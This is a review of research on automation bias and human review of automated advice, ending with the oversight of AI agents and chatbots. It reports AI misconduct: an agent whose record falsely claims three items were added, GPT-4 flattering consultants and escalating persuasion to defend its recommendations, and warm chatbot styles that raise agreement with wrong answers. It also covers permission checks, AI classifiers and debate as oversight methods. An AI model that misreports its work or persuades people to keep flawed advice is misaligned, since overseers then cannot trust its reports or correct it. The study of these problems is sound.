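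People took 1.3 seconds on average to give their first answer and 0.5 seconds to give the second, so they evidently didn't search the image again. Kunar thinks they trusted the boxes more than their own judgment. But half a second is enough to glance at a marked spot, and they had already seen the whole image, so effort doesn't explain very well why they still accepted wrong boxes. They also missed 11% of the correctly marked masses, compared with 6% when boxes appeared immediately, so they weren't simply obeying the boxes. Some may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

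Expecting computer help can also make people's first search less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of an image on their first search if they expected to see computer marks afterward.

### Cancers the system missed

When an AI system fails to mark a cancer, professional readers can do much worse than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked at these images with fewer and shorter fixations, or pauses of the eyes on one spot.

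This is what the effort account predicts, because finding an unmarked cancer requires searching everything. But readers who trust the AI would also stop early, because they wouldn't expect to find anything more. The experiment also included unusually many AI errors, so the result doesn't show how many cancers readers miss for this reason in practice.

Even if readers search unmarked areas less carefully, the cancers that AI helps them find can outnumber those they miss as a result. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support increased detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the number of readings by about 44%.

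Marks don't always make people search less. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than they did without the box. But they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. They seem to have used the time they saved finding the spot to examine the rest of the image. But they always read the X-rays with boxes first, so they may have been faster without them partly because they were used to the task or remembered some of the images.

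Matsumoto and colleagues analyzed eye movements only for correct boxes, but they also report each radiologist's accuracy on X-rays where the boxes were wrong or missing. These accuracy figures allow a small test of whether people are better at rejecting a misplaced box than at noticing a missing one. The table shows how many of 12 X-rays each radiologist got right.

| Radiologist | Healthy, no boxes shown | Healthy, false box | Diseased, no boxes shown | Diseased, box missing |
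|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

The results don't support the prediction. The three radiologists lost eight correct answers in total to false boxes and three to missing boxes. The differences between the radiologists are much larger than the difference between the two kinds of error. Both kinds misled Radiologist 2 but seldom misled the other two.

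Radiologist 2 also read the X-rays much faster than the others, typically in about 5 seconds with boxes, and looked at only about half of the lungs. This could reflect a habit of saving effort, strong trust in the boxes, or both. Effort alone doesn't easily explain why false boxes hurt this reader's performance so much, since the boxes were easy to find and inspect. With only three readers and 12 X-rays of each kind, the results are weak evidence.

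### An arrow pointing at the wrong object

Checking advice can take little effort even when rejecting it takes a lot. Warden and colleagues had people wear augmented-reality headsets, which overlay images on the wearer's view, and search a room for one of 48 objects made of toy blocks. Participants saw a picture of the target for 5 seconds before each search. The headset then showed an arrow pointing to the target, a map marking its location, a picture of it, or no cue.

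For 28 of the participants, the target was missing on two of the 12 searches with each cue. On those searches, the arrow or map indicated a lookalike that differed from the target in features such as color and shape. These participants knew the cues could be wrong and could report a missing target by selecting a plain blue block. The table compares the arrow with the picture.

| | Arrow | Picture |
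|---|---|---|
| Correct when the target was there | 89% | 80% |
| Correct when the target was missing | 13% | 43% |
| Average time for wrong answers when the target was missing | 11 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Average time for right answers when the target was missing | 41 seconds | 52 seconds |

(At one point the paper gives 57% instead of 43%, but only 43% fits its overall figure for all three cues.)

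People who followed the arrow to the lookalike could have checked it quickly by comparing it with their memory of the target. But if it didn't seem to match, they had to consider whether the real target was elsewhere in the room. Rejecting the lookalike took about 30 seconds longer than accepting it. With the picture, people had to search the room in any case, so concluding that the target was missing took only about 14 seconds longer than choosing a wrong object. They were also much more likely to reach the right conclusion than with the arrow. Results for the map closely resembled those for the arrow.

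This is some of the better evidence that effort affects what people accept, but the cues differed in ways other than effort. The picture let people compare objects directly instead of relying on memory. It also never pointed to the lookalike, so people who chose the wrong object with the picture had not followed wrong advice. The response times come from very few searches, and more careful people may have both taken longer and noticed more errors.

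The arrow may also have captured people's attention. Warden and colleagues cite an experiment in which soldiers searched for targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a handheld display when it was right, but misled them more when it pointed to something that wasn't a target. In related work, people with headset cues noticed fewer important threats that the system hadn't marked. Effort can explain part of this, because the arrow makes it easy to go straight to one object. But people who overlooked an obvious threat nearby weren't avoiding a difficult check.

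### What experience changes

Experienced readers are better at rejecting wrong advice, though far from immune to it. In the grading experiment mentioned earlier, from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the 27 radiologists saw 50 suggested grades. The first ten were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*

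| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases could conclude that its beginners were as good as its experts.

The inexperienced radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and gave a wrong grade to about 80% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. If those wrong grades matched the suggestions, they accepted right and wrong advice about equally often, and any checking they did failed to help them tell the two apart. The very experienced radiologists accepted at most 54.5% of the wrong suggestions.

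The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the suggestions. The figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, rather than readings with and without AI, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult for anyone. The suggestions were also wrong three times in ten, far more often than radiologists would encounter with a system in clinical use.

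It is also unclear why experience helped. A suggested grade applies to the whole mammogram, so checking it takes about as much work as grading the mammogram from scratch. Experts can do that work faster, which would support the effort account. They also have more reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's, which would support the trust account. Or they may recognize things that beginners don't. Records of where the radiologists looked would help distinguish these possibilities, and according to RSNA, a radiology society, the researchers planned to use eye tracking next.

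### Effort, attention and trust

The effort account works best as an explanation of why people miss things that a system hasn't marked. People search less when targets are rare, uncover less of a harmless bag when an aid is available, and look less at mammograms on which AI has missed a cancer. Airport screeners, who had to search every bag anyway, still found most of the bombs the detector missed. The main exception is the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, in which two of the three radiologists did no worse when a box was missing.

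Effort does less to explain why people accept a wrong mark. A box takes only a glance to inspect, yet Kunar's participants accepted wrong boxes about as often after searching the image themselves as when they saw the boxes immediately. The augmented-reality results suggest that effort could include the work of finding an alternative as well as the work of checking the advice. That makes sense when rejecting an object means searching a whole room for another one, but it doesn't apply to someone who has already searched a mammogram, found nothing, and only has to give the same answer again.

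Attention explains the missed knives better than effort or trust does. Screeners rejected many of the misplaced frames and didn't trust the detector much, but they still missed knives outside the frames. Attention doesn't explain why people accept what is inside a misplaced frame, because they are already looking there.

Trust can explain those acceptances, but perhaps only for people who can't interpret the image well themselves. A student who sees a box around an ambiguous patch of tissue has little evidence that the box is wrong, and may reasonably assume that the computer has detected something. An expert may recognize the same patch as normal. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes that AI helps most when people can check its output easily, as when it marks a spot on an image, and least when checking requires working out the whole answer again. This hypothesis is untested, and Kunar's results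 suggest that it is incomplete, because people may still struggle to judge a spot after the AI has marked it.

The same review cites an experiment in which doctors received identical wrong advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. If doctors had followed it because they especially trusted machines, the advice attributed to AI should have reduced their accuracy more. They may instead have been unsure of their own reading and willing to accept a plausible answer from any source they considered competent.

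## Review procedures that help people reject wrong advice

Reviewers who haven't formed an opinion have little to set against a plausible recommendation, so an obvious remedy is to have them answer before they see the advice. Other remedies include warning reviewers about mistakes, explaining the advice, and testing reviewers with deliberate errors. To reject wrong advice, a reviewer must look at the evidence, take it in, suspect an error and override the recommendation. Each remedy targets at least one of these four steps.

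### Answering before seeing the advice

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. They all read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group answered, saw AI advice, and answered again. Another saw the advice before answering, and the third had no AI.

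Half of the advice was wrong but sounded professional. For example, one scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work, and the wrong advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement. The table compares people's final answers with those of an expert panel.

| | Answered first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: plan and reason both right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
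| Wrong advice: plan and reason both copied from the AI | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right advice: plan and reason both right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

People who choose a plan and a reason before seeing the advice can hardly avoid taking in some of the evidence. If the advice then differs from their answer, they have grounds to suspect it, but they may still accept it. In about 10% of the cases with wrong advice, trainees who answered first changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

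When the advice was wrong, trainees who answered before seeing it did about as well as those without AI, who got roughly half of the scenarios right. Trainees who saw the advice first did worse. Answering first seems to have prevented most of the harm from wrong advice, but it can't correct mistakes that people would have made alone.

It is less clear how often answering first leads people to reject right advice. When the advice was right, people who answered first did one percentage point worse, or roughly four points worse after adjusting for how well people did on an earlier test. Either gap could be due to chance. If answering first gains 16 points when the advice is wrong and loses one when it is right, it improves overall accuracy when more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. If it loses four points, that threshold rises to 20%. Many systems are wrong less often than that, but answering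 first could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

Some people may reject good advice because they are attached to their own answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it when an AI system disagreed.

Yan's experiment doesn't show how much time the procedure takes. The group that saw the advice first took somewhat longer, but those trainees also got an extra prompt to reread each scenario. At work, people who see the advice first can accept it within seconds, so making them answer first would probably slow them down.

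Requiring people to answer before they see a system's advice is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing the system so that people must think before they can accept its advice. Other designs delay the advice or show it only on request. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues compared three cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations. People accepted wrong advice less often with the forcing designs, but liked them less. Staff who dislike a procedure may try to avoid it, for example by entering a careless first answer.

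The procedure also depends on people's ability to judge the case. Searching first did little to protect Kunar's untrained participants from boxes wrongly placed on healthy mammograms.

### Warning people about errors

A warning could make people look at the evidence more carefully, or make them more inclined to suspect an error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people. Participants sorted pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. Most participants also saw an AI recommendation for each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on all ten samples with one mix of colors, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right on the other 50. Everyone then sorted 25 more samples without AI.

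In the first experiment, some people read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. In the other two experiments, the warning said only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged samples with the mix the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with AI | Errors after AI was switched off |
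|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 13.5% |
| 2 | No warning | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The warnings took almost no time and didn't noticeably increase errors on samples where the AI was right. But their benefits were inconsistent. The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but the same wording made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference could be due to chance.

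In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, whether or not they had read the warning. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. They could also judge the samples without the AI, since people working alone rarely got them wrong. Most of them would soon have learned without a warning that the AI sometimes makes mistakes, and the warning didn't identify which recommendations to doubt.

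Warnings may be more effective when people have to find the evidence themselves. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants told about possible system errors checked more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this correlation doesn't prove that the extra checking improved their choices.

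### Explaining the advice

An explanation can help people take in the evidence and spot a mistake, but only if they read it. In Spillner and colleagues' study, 283 people looked at data on university students and predicted who would drop out. They then saw the prediction of an AI system that was right about 73% of the time, and answered again. Some also saw which facts had influenced the prediction, shown as a bar chart, a written description or highlighting in the data table.

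To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling people to choose the incorrect answer. Of those who saw this explanation, 87% failed the test. But it came with the easiest case, on which everyone had already answered correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read further. Some may also have read the instruction and ignored it because they knew the answer was wrong. The result shows that people often skip explanations of advice they already agree with, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when they disagree.

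People answered on their own, saw the AI's prediction, and then answered again. They spent about twice as long on the second answer when the AI disagreed with their first. In those disagreements, they switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the predictions, but this was no better than the AI alone.

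Written explanations took the most time, about four times as long as no explanation, and were the most persuasive. When people with no experience of AI disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations made them more willing to accept the AI's answer but hardly better at telling whether it was right. People with AI experience did better, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

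Unlike the highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, these explanations didn't show whether the AI was right, only which facts had influenced it.

### Showing the system's working and its confidence

A system can also show its calculations, which researchers call transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, it also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered, so when it made a mistake, students could see that it had left out a condition or used a wrong number.

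Students accepted 91% of the right advice when they saw the calculations, compared with 86% when they didn't. But seeing the calculations barely changed how much of the wrong advice they rejected (73% compared with 72%), even though the mistakes were on the screen. With the calculations, they also decided about a second faster and trusted the aid more. The display was still worth having, because overall accuracy works out to about 86.5% with the calculations and 82.5% without them.

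Tatasciore and colleagues cite similar experiments in which transparency mainly made people more likely to accept right advice, and one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which it made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore's team suggests that people may not study the extra information closely enough to test the advice.

About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90% and 60%. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice that the aid was somewhat confident in, compared with 64% of the wrong advice that it was highly confident in. But they also accepted less of the right advice when the aid was less confident (87% compared with 91%). Overall, they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than students who saw no labels.

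The labels changed how willing the students were to accept advice, but didn't help them find mistakes in particular recommendations. Pilots in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues also describe, followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft less often when they saw how confident the system was. But many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

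### Planting errors on purpose

Some airports use software that inserts artificial images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then shows screeners whether they found them. A hospital or law firm could similarly add wrong recommendations to an AI system's advice and reveal each one before anyone acted on it.

Planted errors would give reviewers a reason to look and would make their suspicions correct more often. The reviewer in the earlier example suspects 70% of wrong recommendations and 15% of right ones. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, fewer than one in twenty suspicions will be correct, and the reviewer may learn to ignore them. If planted errors raise the share of wrong recommendations to 5%, about one in five will be correct. The reviewer would also find out which suspicions were correct, unlike the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments who never learned that a chatbot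 had misled them.

The extra vigilance from planted errors also leads reviewers to reject more good advice, because they override more of the real advice even though it is no less reliable than before. Checking every suspicion before overriding the advice would avoid some of these mistakes but would take more time. Reviewers also have to spend time on the planted cases.

Experiments with simulated failures suggest that planting errors in an AI's recommendations could help reviewers reject wrong advice, but the errors would need to vary. Students in the capsule experiment became more careful after the aid made an early mistake, but those in Bahner and colleagues' experiment guarded only against the kind of failure they had experienced. Reviewers might likewise learn to spot the planted errors but miss real ones that look different.

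Planting errors also lets an organization measure how often its reviewers catch them, because it knows which recommendations are wrong. If a team catches 70 of 100 planted errors, it would probably catch between about 60% and 78% of similar ones in the long run. An organization that relies on real errors has to wait for them to occur and may never learn about those that everyone missed.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

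Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools for reviewers who trust a system too much. One is a reflection machine, which shows reviewers questions about a recommendation before they can act on it, such as why the system made it or what else could explain the evidence. It might also show a note that the patient is unusual. Haselager and colleagues have proposed such tools for medicine.

A defeater is a built-in signal that a recommendation may be wrong. An undercutting defeater signals a possible problem with the data behind the recommendation, such as a poor-quality scan. A rebutting defeater shows evidence for a different conclusion, such as laboratory results more typical of a disease other than the one the system diagnosed.

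Both tools are meant to raise suspicion, and a rebutting defeater also makes contrary evidence easier to take in. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for both but do not report testing whether either makes people less likely to accept wrong advice. They do cite research suggesting that prompts to reflect can make people more critical.

Reviewers might get used to a reflection machine and ignore its questions, as Skitka's students ignored a prompt to "Verify" the aid's instructions. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but think that unpredictable questions tailored to the reviewer's previous answers would be harder to dismiss. Rebutting defeaters have better indirect support from Skitka's written scenarios, which showed people the contrary evidence and removed the average bias toward the computer.

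A reviewer might also trust the reflection machine too much. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions instead of stating facts, so there is less for people to accept uncritically. But questions can also steer people. If a tool asks about a patient's age but not about a suspicious shadow on the scan, the reviewer may assume the shadow doesn't matter.

Both tools take time, so they don't suit decisions that people must make within seconds. Too many defeaters could also overwhelm reviewers or lead them to ignore the signals. Neither tool gives much help to someone who already sees the conflict and defers anyway, although Jovchevski and colleagues propose them mainly for this problem. Evidence that the reviewer has already weighed is unlikely to change their mind, and a question won't protect them from blame if they override the system.

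### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must enable the people overseeing these systems to understand what the systems can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the systems' output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

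According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules won't apply until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. By October 2026 only one of these standards, on quality management, had come out, and the others were still in development.

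Awareness of automation bias has mostly to do with whether people suspect that advice is wrong, and the warning experiments suggest that it won't reliably change what they accept. A requirement to make people aware is also hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company gave overseers a leaflet about automation bias, but can't easily check whether they had it in mind when they approved a particular decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the Act doesn't deal adequately with bias caused by design and context, because it focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems. For example, a provider can't control how many cases an employer gives each reviewer per hour, or whether the employer punishes people for overriding the system.

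The Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These people need authority for the last of the four steps, because someone who knows a recommendation is wrong must still be able to reject it.

*Article 14* sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. A second reviewer helps most if they look at the evidence independently. Peter LoDuca didn't do this before he signed the *Mata* brief.

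### Can people do what the rules assume?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules depend on abilities people often lack. Reviewers are supposed to override an algorithm's advice when it is wrong, but in experiments people follow bad advice and reject good advice. Green thinks such rules can do harm, because human oversight makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame onto the reviewer when the system fails.

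Green proposes institutional oversight instead. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The agency's proposal would then need democratic review and approval.

How well people review advice depends partly on the procedure. Yan's trainees, for example, resisted wrong advice better when they answered before seeing it. Reviewers can be useful even if they miss most errors, as long as they seldom reject good advice. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer catches 30 of the 100 errors. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the good recommendations, that adds 18 errors, so the review prevents 12 errors overall. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 5%, that adds 45 errors, and the organization ends up with 15 more errors than it would have had without the review.

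This reply applies only to well-tested oversight, not to a rule that merely requires a person to be present and aware of automation bias. Accepting it therefore means accepting much of what Green asks for, since an organization would have to measure how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they reject good advice before relying on them. The reply is also weaker when reviewers couldn't make the decision well on their own. When the advice was wrong, even the trainees who answered first got nearly half of the scenarios wrong.

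## Human oversight of AI agents and chatbots

A pilot who doubts a fire warning can compare it with a few instruments. It is harder to check the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of actions such as visiting websites or running code. The result may depend on dozens of steps, any of which could be wrong, and there may be no single check that would reveal a mistake. Sometimes people don't agree on what a correct result would be. A long answer from a chatbot is hard to check for the same reasons.

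### Reviewing an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its user a record of each step. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 participants got a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. The right answer was debatable, because ticket prices varied by day and the people who noticed this wanted to handle it in different ways.

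Some participants had doubts and went ahead anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another believed the agent's record that it had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

In the second study, people used three kinds of summary to judge finished tasks. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong results when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still fail because of one badly executed step, which a flowchart tends to hide.

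For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, linking each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary display. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
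| Correct results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because nobody rejected a correct result, and a difference of two decisions could easily be due to chance. People who missed an error also became more confident that there wasn't one.

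The interface put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. The marks looked like the results of a check but only repeated the information in doubt, like the barcode scan that reassured Brooke Levitt. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, but it provides no evidence that a tidier account of an agent's work is enough to reveal the agent's mistakes.

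### Checking without finding the evidence

Many people who use agents to write code mainly check whether the result works. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several described approving work they hadn't evaluated. Some did it knowingly, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realized they had done it only when something failed, as when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

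The same team then ran an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

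One task was to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges and refunds, and the defective code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with canceled charges. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance when it should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each person got.

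| What the participant did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Only five of these cases resemble those of the capsule students who opened the right readings without taking in what they showed. Far more often, people checked something but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. The capsule students had learned which readings to open for each fault, but a programmer has to think of a possible defect before testing for it. People may have made many of the general checks to save effort, since asking the agent to "check" its code takes seconds. But less experienced programmers also fixed fewer defects, which suggests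 that some people didn't know what to look for.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the supplied tests, but more of them recognized the defect. Practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

An obvious failure seems to have helped only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the tests had visibly failed in the task just before, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one trouble-free task in between. The capsule students, by contrast, stayed careful for much longer after an early mistake. However, the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others.

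### What approval rates show

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. When the agent presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

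A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. A user who approves 97% rejects 30 in every 1,000, and at least 29 of those are safe. That user might be too cautious, might be rejecting commands for reasons other than danger, or might be clicking at random. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The difference between approval rates for plans and permissions is also hard to interpret, since people may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

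Anthropic had a research company test whether people notice dangerous requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests.

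The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so the experiment may overstate how many dangerous commands users let through. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, an AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

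Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have made little difference. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected only six of those. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. This suggests that a person who approves a long stream of mostly harmless requests adds very little protection, though it doesn't rule out people being useful reviewers of agents.

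Many Claude Code users have evidently decided that its permission requests aren't worth answering. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system.

### Chatbots with a search engine beside them

People can check a chatbot's factual claims by searching the web. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button to search the web, or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

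Most of the 199 participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Eighty-two visited sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 on none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to check, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust only at the end of the study. Since the chatbot gave everyone some wrong answers, checking may have led some people to trust it less.

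Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. Someone who searched could therefore find the same mistake and take it as confirmation instead of rejecting it. Consulting other AI systems was associated with higher accuracy, but mainly when the chatbot was already right. When it was wrong, the association was small and could have been due to chance.

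Half of the participants saw the answers in a warm style, with emojis, an opening that called the question amazing, and a friendly offer to continue. The content was otherwise the same. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, though it just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether or not the answer is right. The warm style didn't significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. There were four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer may have chosen another wrong one.

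### Challenging the model

A reviewer who doubts a chatbot's answer can also challenge it in the conversation, as Steven Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

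When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their partnership. Jones and colleagues had instructed their assistants to be persuasive, but these consultants were using GPT-4 for ordinary analysis.

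Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that GPT-4 is a model from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of the answers GPT-4 defended may have been reasonable. Walsh also doesn't report how often the consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of how GPT-4 responded to challenges than of how much harm its responses did.

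Language models can also change their answers too readily when challenged. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested several models and found that a rebuttal with full reasoning changed their answers 56.1% of the time on average, while one type of casual rebuttal changed them 84.5% of the time.

Challenging a model's answer helps a reviewer only if the model responds differently when it is wrong. If it defends nearly every answer, or abandons nearly every answer, its response doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the conversation, and Walsh recommends that companies train employees to look for it.

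### Judging answers beyond one's own expertise

Checking becomes even harder when reviewers couldn't have done the task themselves. Scalable oversight is research into how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't fully judge. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. This works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Another method uses AI systems to help people find flaws in an answer. Developers also want to use reviewers' judgments to train more capable systems, so mistakes could affect how those systems behave.

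In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple versions of these ideas with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions, discussed them with a language model, and answered again. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. The conversations raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but people would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time.

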